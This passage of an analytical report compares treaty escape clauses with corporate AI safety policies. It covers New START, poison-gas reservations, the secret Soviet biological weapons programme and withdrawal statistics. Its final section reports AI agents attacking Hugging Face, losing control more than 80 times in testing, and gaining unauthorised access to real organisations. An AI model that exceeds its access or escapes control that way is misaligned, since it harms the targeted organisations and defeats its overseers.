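The United States chose countermeasures. In March 2023 it stopped sending Russia twice-yearly data on US forces. In June it stopped reporting the movements of its missiles and launchers, withheld data from missile flight tests and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. It called these measures proportionate and reversible, and offered to lift them if Russia complied again.

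The American countermeasures were probably lawful by the standards of the Danube case, because they closely matched what Russia was doing and the United States could have reversed them within days. But they did not bring Russia back into compliance. Russia had already decided it could manage without the American information, so losing more of it added little pressure.

Neither government suspended the treaty's limits. Russia announced at the outset that it would observe them until the treaty expired, and the United States said it would too. Both also continued to give notice of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. The suspensions left the most important part of the treaty, its limits, in place but removed the best means of checking compliance. In its last declaration, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. In January 2025 the State Department reported that it could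 not confirm that Russia had stayed within the limit throughout 2024, and that Russia might have exceeded it slightly for part of the year.

### After the treaty expired

New START ended on 5 February 2026. It would have ended that day even without the suspension, because it allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump turned this down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new era of arms control that included China.

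When New START expired, no treaty limited US and Russian strategic weapons for the first time in decades. Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments talked. Those months passed without a new agreement. In July, Russian ambassador Gennady Gatilov said the United States had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons again, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. Gatilov acknowledged that Washington was not yet talking about directly increasing its number of warheads.

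Russia has since sent mixed signals. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 5 December Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov doubted that reviving the earlier agreements would be useful, according to the newspaper Kommersant.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has little reason to accept limits now. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts its arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with over 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. The Arms Control Association's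 editorial proposes that all three countries, along with Britain and France, freeze the size of their forces while they negotiate.

### The Geneva Protocol's conditional ban

Governments can also decide in advance what a breach will release them from. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, but not their production or possession. When France, the Soviet Union and Britain joined between 1926 and 1930, they attached conditions called reservations. The ban would bind them only towards other parties, and would stop binding them towards an enemy if that enemy or its allies broke it. Dozens of other states added similar reservations.

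Some countries joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol with reservations that made it, in effect, a promise not to use gas first. The reservations did not require notice, a waiting period or a proportionate response. They also released a state from a ban meant to protect people from suffering. The rules later set out in Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties might not have allowed a state to suspend such a ban.

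In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany assured one another that they would observe the protocol if their enemies did. Apart from a few reported incidents, their armies did not use gas against each other during the Second World War, although both sides had large stocks. This restraint applied only to fighting, and Germany murdered Jews and other victims in gas chambers on an enormous scale.

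### Why the armies held back

Fear of retaliation was probably the main reason Germany did not use gas against the Allies. Churchill warned in 1942 that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would use it against German cities. Germany had developed nerve agents far deadlier than anything the Allies possessed, but its leaders seem to have believed that the Allies might have them too. As the Allies gained control of the air, German cities also became more exposed to a gas attack.

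Gas was also awkward to use. It could slow an advancing army by contaminating the ground ahead, and the German army depended on horses, which are hard to protect. Britain had distributed about 38 million gas masks to civilians by the Munich crisis in 1938, which made a surprise attack less effective. Many officers also disliked gas.

The reservations explain much less. Germany had joined the protocol without one, and the United States had not ratified it, yet both behaved much like Britain. President Roosevelt promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas unless its enemies did. Britain was prepared to break its promise. In 1940 its commanders planned to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed on British beaches, even if Germany had not used gas first. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military advisers to consider gas attacks on Germany. They advised against it mainly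 because of the military consequences, including retaliation against British cities.

In Ethiopia and China too, the victim's ability to retaliate mattered more than its enemy's legal commitments under the protocol. Italy, which had joined without a reservation, used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Japan, which had not ratified the protocol, used gas in China. Neither victim could respond in kind on any scale.

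The condition may still have helped a little. It let governments keep gas for retaliation without appearing to plan a violation, and made clear to their enemies what would provoke its use. But it meant that wrongly believing the enemy had used gas could end the ban. In December 1943, German bombers sank an American ship in the Italian port of Bari. The ship was secretly carrying about 2,000 mustard gas bombs, kept in case Germany used gas first. The gas killed dozens of people, and doctors did not at first know where it had come from. If the Allies had blamed Germany, Britain's reservation would not have required Britain to investigate before retaliating.

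France, Russia and Britain withdrew their reservations between 1996 and 2002, after joining the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention bans chemical weapons even in retaliation and requires its members to destroy their stocks.

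## Secret violation instead of withdrawal in the Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, went further than the Geneva Protocol's ban on use. Its parties promise never to develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, and to destroy any they already have or convert them to peaceful use. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty, joined it, and violated it from the day it took effect.

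The Soviet Union could easily have left the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty text, published in Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), East Germany's law gazette, contains the same supreme interests clause as the NPT, which allows withdrawal with three months' notice. Cheating was also easy, because the convention has no inspections. Britain's original draft provided for on-site verification, but *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union removed this from the final text. A party that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

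### Biopreparat

The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks in 1971–72. At the end of 1971, a few months before the convention was signed, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme, which dated from 1928. In 1973–74 it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that did weapons research under cover of making vaccines and other medicines. Biopreparat's scientists used new genetic engineering techniques to create bacteria that could survive antibiotics.

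Biopreparat had perhaps 30,000 to 40,000 staff. The whole programme employed 65,000, according to a review of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a 2012 history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, divided among Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Biopreparat worked on bacteria at its centre in Obolensk, south of Moscow, and on viruses at its Vector institute in Siberia. The army had its own laboratories and tested weapons in the open air on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea.

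At least seven or eight factories stood ready to make biological agents in wartime. Together they could have started producing thousands of tons within a year of the order. They did not need to hold any weapons in peacetime, so even an inspector might have struggled to tell one from an ordinary vaccine plant.

By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. Medium bombers would have sprayed the agents or dropped them in small bombs, and these aircraft could reach Alaska but not the rest of the United States. Some accounts describe germ warheads on intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence of them and concludes that the targets would have been in Europe and China.

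### The anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors gave American specialists a detailed version of this story, in which 96 people fell ill and 64 of them died, all of intestinal anthrax.

American intelligence suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, but relied mostly on second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who reviewed the intelligence, had early doubts, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. After the 1988 presentations, Meselson and several other specialists still found the meat explanation plausible, though they wanted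 more evidence.

They got it after the Soviet Union collapsed. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, describe visits to the city in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from other sources:

- a government list of 68 dead, drawn up to compensate their families
- interviews about 43 of the dead and 9 survivors
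- gravestones in the part of a cemetery set aside for anthrax victims
- pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies

The team removed three people from the list because preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man. That gave 66 deaths, along with 11 known survivors.

The researchers then worked out where patients had been in the first week of April. Of the 66 patients whose home and workplace they knew, some of whom had survived, 60 had worked, lived or attended army reserve classes in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from Compound 19. The reservists' classes had begun on Monday 2 April. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever did so during the rest of the month. Farther along the same line, livestock died of anthrax in six villages, up to 50 kilometres away. A cloud of spores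 released from the laboratory on 2 April could explain this pattern, which bad meat could not.

Ken Alibek, formerly Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter.

The study traced the anthrax to the laboratory but could not prove that the laboratory was making weapons. Officers there said they had been developing a vaccine, which the convention allows. Meselson and colleagues estimated that the cloud contained between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores, an amount that a vaccine laboratory might well have. The best physical evidence of the Soviet programme therefore took more than a decade to collect and was still consistent with permitted vaccine work.

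### Defectors and denials

In 1984, the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive biological weapons programme (New Paradigms Forum, *Russian Arms Control Compliance*). In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

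Britain and the United States asked the Soviet government to end the programme in March 1990. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen more times that British and American leaders and officials raised the issue by July 1991. President Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. The same papers show that officials had been discussing since 1986 whether to destroy the weapons stocks and keep everything else.

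Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. As Russia's president, he admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed until that March, and a newspaper quoted him saying that the KGB had acknowledged that the military was responsible for the anthrax deaths. He promised to shut the programme down but left the officers who ran it in their posts.

After more defectors reported that the work was continuing, Russia signed a joint statement with Britain and the United States in September 1992, agreeing to give them access to its military biological laboratories. Russian negotiators then dragged out the talks on how to arrange this access until the talks ended in 1996 without a result. Western governments got into the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites because they were paying to convert those sites to civilian work, but the three main military laboratories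 stayed closed.

### Why it did not leave openly

Researchers have obtained Central Committee papers only from 1986 onwards, fifteen years after the decision to expand the programme, so they have to infer why the Soviet Union chose secrecy. The most obvious reason is that secrecy allowed it to arm while its rivals held back. A withdrawal notice would have ended that advantage, since governments have few reasons to leave a ban on biological weapons other than wanting such weapons. The Soviet Union would also have had to name an extraordinary event that threatened its interests, shortly after the United States had destroyed its own stocks.

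The tariff example used earlier shows how strong this incentive can be. With a discount factor of 0.8, keeping the agreement (3 a year) is worth 15 in total, and leaving openly (1 a year) is worth 5 if the other side responds at once. Cheating while the other side complies (4 a year) is worth 20 if nobody finds out. If the other side has a 10 percent chance each year of discovering the violation and abandoning the agreement, cheating is still worth about 15.7. Complying is better only if that chance is above 12.5 percent.

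Open exit is the worst option in this example even if discovery is certain after a year, because a state that cheats still gets a year's head start. Leaving becomes more attractive than cheating only if discovery brings an extra penalty. With a 10 percent yearly chance of discovery, that penalty would have to exceed 37.5, or two and a half times the value of the agreement. The Soviet Union faced no penalty close to that size. Its rivals mostly complained in private after 1989, when they also wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on German reunification and nuclear arms.

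But the example probably exaggerates how much the Soviet Union would have lost by leaving. The United States gave up biological weapons before the convention existed, largely because it saw little military use for them and had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It did not restart its programme after it accused the Soviet Union in 1984 of cheating. Soviet leaders could not have counted on this restraint in 1972, but American policy seems to have depended less on Soviet compliance than it does in the example.

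Some Soviet officials also believed that the United States was cheating, a belief American agencies had encouraged. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological research, and after November 1969 they used a double agent to report that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The agencies stopped in mid-1971, before the convention was signed but only months before the Soviet decision to expand.

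Leitenberg's accounts differ on how much the deception mattered. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes the history he wrote with Zilinskas as suggesting that it may have led to a massive expansion of anthrax production. In 2014 he concluded from interviews with former officials that it had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both could be true if the Soviet Union would have cheated anyway but made more anthrax because of the false reports. There is no mention of the deception in the Central Committee papers, but they start in 1986, so they are weak evidence of what leaders believed in 1971. Soviet intelligence never located the supposed American programme.

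Even if Soviet leaders believed the reports, they could lawfully have accused the United States in public and given notice of withdrawal, or stayed out of the convention, as France and China did until 1984. A withdrawal clause is meant for a government that joins in good faith and later finds that it can no longer comply, but the Soviet Union had decided to expand its programme before it signed.

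Secrecy within the government made an open withdrawal even less likely. A small group of senior scientists, military officers and arms industry officials kept the programme going, and military officials routinely lied to the Politburo about it. A withdrawal notice would have forced them to explain the programme to diplomats and ministers who might have wanted to end it.

### How much one case can prove

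The Soviet programme shows that an easy, lawful exit does not by itself prevent cheating. The Soviet Union could have withdrawn at any time by sending a letter and waiting three months, but it cheated on a huge scale instead.

North Korea's behaviour suggests that detection is a large part of why some states withdraw from a treaty while others stay in and violate it secretly. North Korea gave notice under the NPT only after inspectors began to uncover its secret violations. The State Department (2025) also accuses it of having an offensive biological programme, but it has been a party to the Biological Weapons Convention since 1987 and has not tried to leave. No inspector has ever asked to see its biological laboratories under that treaty. The comparison is imperfect, because a government may want to advertise a nuclear deterrent, whereas biological weapons are most useful if nobody expects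 them.

But these cases can't show how often withdrawal clauses lead governments to leave openly instead of cheating. Suppose 20 governments want to escape a treaty, and 15 leave lawfully while 5 cheat. Historians will see 15 withdrawals and perhaps one or two exposed cheats, but they won't know how many of the 15 would have cheated if they couldn't leave. Without an exit clause in the ABM Treaty, for example, the United States might still have postponed its missile defence tests, or gone ahead with them.

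The Biological Weapons Convention cannot settle the question because no party has ever withdrawn from it. A fair test would compare the number of secret violations under treaties that are equally hard to monitor but have different exit terms. Nobody can count these violations reliably, because the ones that matter most are still hidden.

### Accusations and verification talks in 2026

The State Department's April 2025 compliance report finds that Russia still has an offensive biological programme, having "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet one. It cites costly renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, where Soviet scientists turned viruses into weapons, and Russia's failure to declare any of its military sites in the annual reports that parties exchange. The published evidence does not fully support this finding, since a secretive defensive programme could look the same from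 outside. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that there was no way to know whether the closed laboratories were still working on weapons. However, the laboratories' history gives Russia more reason to open them if the work is harmless.

Russia also makes accusations. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that in June Russia's defence ministry cited newly released American papers as further evidence that Ukraine had violated the convention. The ministry said the papers included a map of laboratories that studied the germs causing plague, anthrax and other diseases. Public health laboratories also study these germs, so such a map does not show that anyone was making weapons.

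In October 2026 the United States and Russia quarrelled over the death of a worker from a plague research centre in Siberia. Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Russia had given the United States little information. The United States complained that this breached Russia's international health obligations. The reported facts do not support the separate, more serious charge that Russia broke the weapons ban.

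In the 1990s, governments negotiated over a legally binding protocol that would have given the convention a way to check such suspicions, but the talks collapsed in 2001. A working group set up in 2022 has been drafting a package of smaller reforms. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, at least informally. But the group works by consensus, and no government is committed to any part of the text unless all of them accept the whole.

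Iran and Russia had objected at recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned the term "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists export controls on biological materials and technology among the most contested issues. The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a conference of all the parties in 2027. The draft proposes another working group to discuss what verification of compliance might involve, so the convention would still have no inspections even if the session succeeded.

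## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares twelve episodes from the eight cases. Where a treaty names no trigger, the second column gives the government's stated reason.

| Episode | Trigger or stated reason | Who judged | Cost of use | Notice | Did the duty return? | What others did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade safeguards | Injury from imports | National authorities; WTO panels can review | Compensation or retaliation, often delayed | Investigation first | Normally within eight years | Waited, sued or prepared tariffs |
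| Antidumping duties | Low foreign prices that cause injury | National authorities; WTO panels often defer to them | No compensation, but a risk of cases in return | Investigation first | After five years, unless renewed | Many adopted antidumping laws; some retaliated |
| American metal tariffs, 2018 | National security | United States; WTO panels disagreed | Retaliation | None required | No; the rates have risen | Retaliated or made deals |
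| Naval limits, 1936 and 1938 | An outsider's warships | The party that wanted to build | Others could build more too | None in 1936; three months in 1938 | No | Matched the increase or agreed on a higher limit |
| Mine ban exits, 2025–26 | Threat from Russia | Each departing state | Disapproval | Six months | No | The other parties stayed |
| ABM Treaty, 2001–02 | Missile threats from third countries | United States | Limits on Russian defences | Six months | No | Russia signed one treaty and dropped another |
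| NPT, North Korea, 1993 and 2003 | American hostility; in 1993, also inspections | North Korea | None in the treaty | Three months; one day in 2003 | In part, until 2002 | Negotiated, then left its status unsettled |
| INF Treaty, 2019 | Russia's missile and China's arsenal | United States | Limits on Russian missiles | Six months | No | Russia suspended its own duties the same day |
| Open Skies, 2020 | Russian limits on flights | United States | Flights over Russia | Six months | No | Allies stayed; Russia left a year later |
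| New START, 2023 | Aid to Ukraine; disputed launchers | Russia | American data | One week | No; the treaty expired in 2026 | The United States withheld data |
| Poison gas in Europe, 1939–45 | An enemy's use of gas | Each government | Retaliation | None | Nobody invoked the condition | Both sides held back |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1975–92 | None; it cheated in secret | Nobody | None until discovery | None | Promised in 1992, still in doubt | Accused it but did not rearm |

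Safeguard measures are the only departures in the table that have to end by a fixed date. They also combine a domestic trigger, outside review and a requirement to compensate trading partners or face retaliation, which the others mostly lack. No court was available in any of the nine arms control episodes, and almost all of them were responses to what another state was doing. The table therefore can't show whether safeguards stay limited because of their rules or because governments find steel imports less threatening than missiles. Comparisons within trade and within arms control are more informative.

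### Home triggers and rival triggers

A country can impose a safeguard measure without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, and exporting countries that may want to use one later have a reason to tolerate it. Antidumping duties also fall under the WTO and often protect the same steelmakers, but they require a complaint about foreign conduct, and they have spread further as countries that faced them adopted their own antidumping laws.

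Governments use safeguards less than antidumping duties partly because antidumping duties require no compensation. Bown (2002), in *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?*, looks for an explanation in the economic incentives that the 1994 reforms created.

In arms control, when one government cited a rival's conduct to justify a move, the rival usually responded with a move of its own. Russia suspended the INF Treaty on the same day as the United States, and the United States answered Russia's suspension of New START by withholding its own data.

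Poison gas is the main exception, probably because both sides feared retaliation. Russia had much less to fear when it restricted flights over Kaliningrad.

Domestic triggers can also spread from one country to another, as when steel shut out of one market goes to another and injures producers there. The stated trigger can also differ from the real one. Britain cited foreign submarines in 1936, but it would have been short of modern destroyers even without the submarines.

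### Outside judges and self-judging clauses

The United States has used both safeguard and security clauses to protect its steelmakers. It lifted its 2002 safeguard tariffs after losing at the WTO. It also lost at the WTO over its 2018 security tariffs, but it kept them and later doubled the rate on steel.

The US steel tariffs of 2002 and 2018 are the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the record, but other conditions had also changed. In 2003 the WTO had a working appeals court, and the EU's threat of retaliation influenced the US. In 2018 several countries retaliated, with little effect. A ruling seems to matter when the losing government expects consequences for ignoring it.

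Two smaller cases support this. Sweden dropped most of its shoe quotas without any ruling, because it needed the goodwill of the countries that complained. Greece lost in court over Macedonia's NATO bid, but the ruling carried no penalty and Greece kept opposing the bid until Macedonia changed its name.

### Loosening in steps and leaving

When countries departed from only part of an agreement, some of the agreement survived. The naval powers raised their limit on battleships in 1938 but did not abolish it. Open Skies flights continued for years while Russia and the United States restricted each other's routes. Both countries said they would observe New START's warhead limits after they had stopped exchanging data. In contrast, full withdrawal ended the INF Treaty, and neither country that left Open Skies has returned.

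The ABM Treaty doesn't fit this pattern. The United States left it completely, yet the US and Russian arsenals shrank over the next decade and the two countries signed New START in 2010, although some of the harm may have come later. New START is also an exception. Russia suspended only part of it, but it still expired three years later without a successor.

The number of parties to a treaty probably matters as much as how a party leaves. A two-party treaty ends when one side leaves, whereas the mine ban treaty still has 162 members after losing five.

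Six months' notice did not keep the United States in the ABM, INF or Open Skies treaties. In each case it mainly wanted to be free of the treaty or demanded something Russia would not give. North Korea wanted direct talks in 1993, and three months' notice was enough time to start them. A notice period helps most when the departing government is bargaining and the others can meet its demands.

### How often states leave treaties

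Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong, and larger samples are less alarming. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) collected notices of withdrawal from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, using the records of the UN, the International Labour Organization, the Council of Europe and other bodies, and found about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. In ten of the twelve five-year periods, withdrawals were between 0.5 and 1.3 percent of all ratifications registered by then, and the rate stayed level or fell slightly over time.

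Older treaties were more likely to have lost a member. Among treaties from 1945–49, 14 percent had lost one, compared with 3.5 percent overall. This suggests that states leave agreements that have become outdated, although the oldest treaties have also had the most time to lose members.

Many withdrawals are routine. For example, a state that ratifies the new version of some labour conventions automatically leaves the old one. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* counts 1,430 withdrawals across 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010, but classifies only 572 as unilateral, meaning that one state left while others remained bound.

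The two datasets provide little evidence about arms control. Both leave out two-party treaties, including the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START. Helfer also excludes notices that a state retracted before they took effect, which removes some of the most successful uses of a notice period. Of the 222 treaty exits that Schmidt studies most closely, only nine were from security treaties. Neither dataset counts states that stop complying without telling anyone, as the Soviet Union did.

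### Why states leave organisations

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched news archives and other records covering 534 international organisations for a 2025 book, which they summarise in the policy brief *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026). They found 488 exits since 1914, about four-fifths of them voluntary and the rest forced suspensions. The 387 voluntary withdrawals up to 2022 amount to three to four a year, with no recent increase.

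The statistical tests and case studies suggest that states use withdrawal to bargain. States are more likely to leave when their preferences have moved away from those of other members, and when their power is declining, because a weakening state can expect a worse deal if it waits. Nationalist and populist governments are not systematically more likely to leave. States are also no more likely to leave organisations with strict enforcement, which is evidence against the idea that tough rules drive members out.

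By one estimate, states carry out only about one in ten threats to withdraw. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for international mail. It won lower costs and cancelled its withdrawal before the waiting period ended. States may carry out threats to leave regional organisations more often. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) count more than 120 such threats and over 50 exits since 1945, though some of those exits may have come without a threat.

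About half of the states that leave an organisation later return to it. The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, twice and rejoined twice, and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. Hardly any states returned in the arms control cases. An organisation usually survives a withdrawal and lets the state rejoin, whereas a two-party treaty ends and has to be negotiated again, perhaps after both sides have built the weapons it banned.

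Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also find that one exit doesn't usually lead to others. The risk of further exits is higher when a powerful state goes first. After Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, eight more countries had left by 2017. Departures can also cluster because several members share a grievance, as whaling countries did over quotas and a later moratorium. The mine ban exits look more like a case of shared grievance, since all five countries were worried about Russia.

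Organisations usually survive the withdrawal of member states. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), by the same two researchers, casts doubt on a general link between withdrawals and an organisation's death. The risk does rise when founding members leave, according to their policy brief.

### The price of leaving

Most withdrawal clauses set no penalty, but a state that leaves a treaty still loses some cooperation from the remaining members. Schmidt compares how often those members and similar states outside the treaty joined other treaties to which the departing state already belonged. The two groups had followed the same trend before the withdrawal. Over the seven years from the withdrawal, the members joined 7.9 percent fewer of these treaties than the outsiders did.

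For a typical treaty with 25 other members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. This modest loss comes from the remaining members. States outside the treaty did not noticeably change their behaviour, although they could also see the withdrawal. If withdrawing had created a general reputation for unreliability, it would have affected both groups.

Exits that attracted more attention had larger effects, and withdrawals from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects. These findings fit the cases only loosely. The United States gave up little by leaving the INF Treaty, which Russia was already violating, and much more by leaving Open Skies, yet it left both within two years of each other.

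### States that expect to leave ask for a way out

Governments choose whether to include withdrawal clauses, and they have the most reason to ask for one when they already expect trouble. Because of this selection problem, a withdrawal does not by itself show that the clause caused it.

Suppose there are 100 treaties, half on volatile subjects and half on stable ones. A party abandons 30 percent of the volatile treaties and 10 percent of the stable ones, regardless of what the text allows. Negotiators put an easy exit into 40 of the volatile treaties and 10 of the stable ones. Parties will then abandon 13 of the 50 treaties with an easy exit (26 percent) and 7 of the 50 without one (14 percent). The treaties with an easy exit are abandoned nearly twice as often, even though the clause has no effect.

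Real treaties show a similar pattern. Helfer describes a study by Koremenos and Nau that found withdrawal clauses in 60 percent of a random sample of 142 treaties. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, while more than half of the security agreements did not. Schmidt's figures imply about 19 first exits per 100 human rights treaties, 12 per 100 economic treaties and 4 per 100 security treaties. The clauses might encourage exits, or governments might leave them out where an exit would be most dangerous. The samples also differ, since most of the 142 treaties have only two parties and Schmidt's have more.

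Koremenos's larger sample supports the view that governments choose clauses deliberately. It contains 234 agreements drawn at random from the UN's treaty register, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the first chapter of the resulting book, argues that states fit each agreement's terms to the problem they face. For instance, 63 percent of disarmament agreements formally involve an international organisation in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. If negotiators choose monitoring terms this carefully, they probably choose exit terms carefully too.

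*The Political Economy of Designing International Trade Institutions* (Kucik 2010) finds that a country's mix of domestic industries strongly predicts the design of its trade agreements. The same industries can later press the government to use whatever flexibility it obtained, so they may be a cause of both the clause and its use.

Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, try to correct for this in the case of antidumping. Countries that join the WTO are also more likely to set up an antidumping system, so influence runs in both directions. After modelling the choice to set up a system, they find that countries with one are significantly more likely to join the WTO, accept tighter limits on their tariffs and charge lower tariffs in practice. This is the best statistical evidence here that flexibility can deepen an agreement.

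The evidence isn't conclusive. Corrections of this kind usually depend on finding something that affects whether a country has an antidumping system but doesn't otherwise affect its tariffs, which is rare. Moore and Zanardi found no such benefit among developing countries.

A withdrawal clause can also be useful even if no one invokes it. The United States might not have signed the 1963 test ban without one, yet it stayed in the treaty even after China's first nuclear test. Counting withdrawals misses the treaties that were never made because they lacked such a clause.

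## Where the precedents fail to fit corporate AI policies

A government that signs a treaty gets promises from other governments in return, but an AI developer that publishes a safety framework gets none. Anthropic called its approach "exportable" in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) and hoped to set a standard that others would adopt, but its competitors had no obligation to do so. A competitor with weak protections has therefore broken no agreement. The closest precedents are the naval clauses of the 1930s and the mine ban exits, in which governments responded to a state outside the treaty.

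Loosening a safety policy is easier for a company than loosening a treaty commitment is for a government, because the company's policy has no second party. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a government accepts a penalty for using an escape clause because it wants to keep the other side's cooperation. A developer that weakens its protections has no such cooperation to lose, so any penalty has to come from customers, employees, investors or regulators. The lack of a second party also has an advantage. When Britain raised its destroyer limit in 1936, the United States and Japan gained a right to build more. One developer's decision gives nobody else new rights, although it may meet the conditions for using another developer's escape clause.

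Corporate AI policies also don't compensate the people put at risk when a developer loosens its protections. In trade law, exporting countries hurt by a safeguard measure can negotiate for lower tariffs on other goods or retaliate. If a developer weakens its protections against biological weapons, most of the people at risk are members of the public, who have no similar way to respond. Footnote 17 of Anthropic's policy comes closest to compensation, with a promise to invest in arguing for regulation if Anthropic uses the exception. Because a developer bears so little of the harm itself, the conditions for loosening its protections should arguably be stricter than those in trade law.

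### A policy that the board can rewrite

A government can lawfully depart from its treaty duties only if the treaty or general law allows it, whereas a company's board can simply amend its safety framework. An escape clause therefore gives a company little extra freedom, but it may add a duty to explain. If OpenAI uses its clause, it has to confirm the facts about its rival and acknowledge the change. It could avoid both requirements by rewriting the framework.

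A company will rewrite its policy if doing so brings less work and bad publicity than using the escape clause. Stricter conditions on the clause therefore help only if rewriting is at least as burdensome as using it. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the old requirements without invoking the escape clause in footnote 17, which suggests that rewriting is less burdensome.

### Speed, secrecy and recall

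Six months' notice is normal for a treaty but very long for AI. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company took less than a month in 2026 to go from suspecting that its Astra model had Critical cyber capabilities to concluding that it did. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July, most with small changes. If a developer had to wait six months before responding to a rival's model, the rival might have replaced that model by then.

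A shorter wait could still be useful. Anthropic asks the outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days. A company could wait that long before weakening a protection, which would at least give critics time to find mistakes in its account of the rival.

Some of a rival's protections are fairly easy to check. Anyone with access to a released model can ask it for dangerous help and see what it does, whereas outsiders had no way to test Russia's 9M729 missile themselves. But outsiders can't see how well a rival guards its model weights or monitors models still in development.

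The rival may not know what its own systems have done either. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, notes that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses it of withholding details despite subpoenas. Anthropic also disclosed in July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

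If a state attorney general struggles to get this information, a competitor is unlikely to do better. A clause triggered by a released model is therefore much safer than one triggered by what a rival is supposedly doing in private.

Loosening a safety policy is also harder to undo than suspending a trade commitment. A government can lift a tariff and sometimes refund it. A developer can take a model off its servers, but it can't take back instructions a user has already received. If it has published the model's weights, or a thief has copied them, it can't withdraw the model at all. Trade law lets governments impose provisional tariffs in an emergency and finish the investigation later, but a developer needs to prove that loosening is justified before it relaxes safeguards on a dangerous model.

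### Competition law

Developers could solve some of these problems by making promises to each other, but doing so may breach competition law. American and European law both restrict agreements between competitors, and an agreement to delay new models would limit what customers can buy. A company that changes its own policy using public information has made no agreement, so unilateral clauses are legally safer than joint ones.

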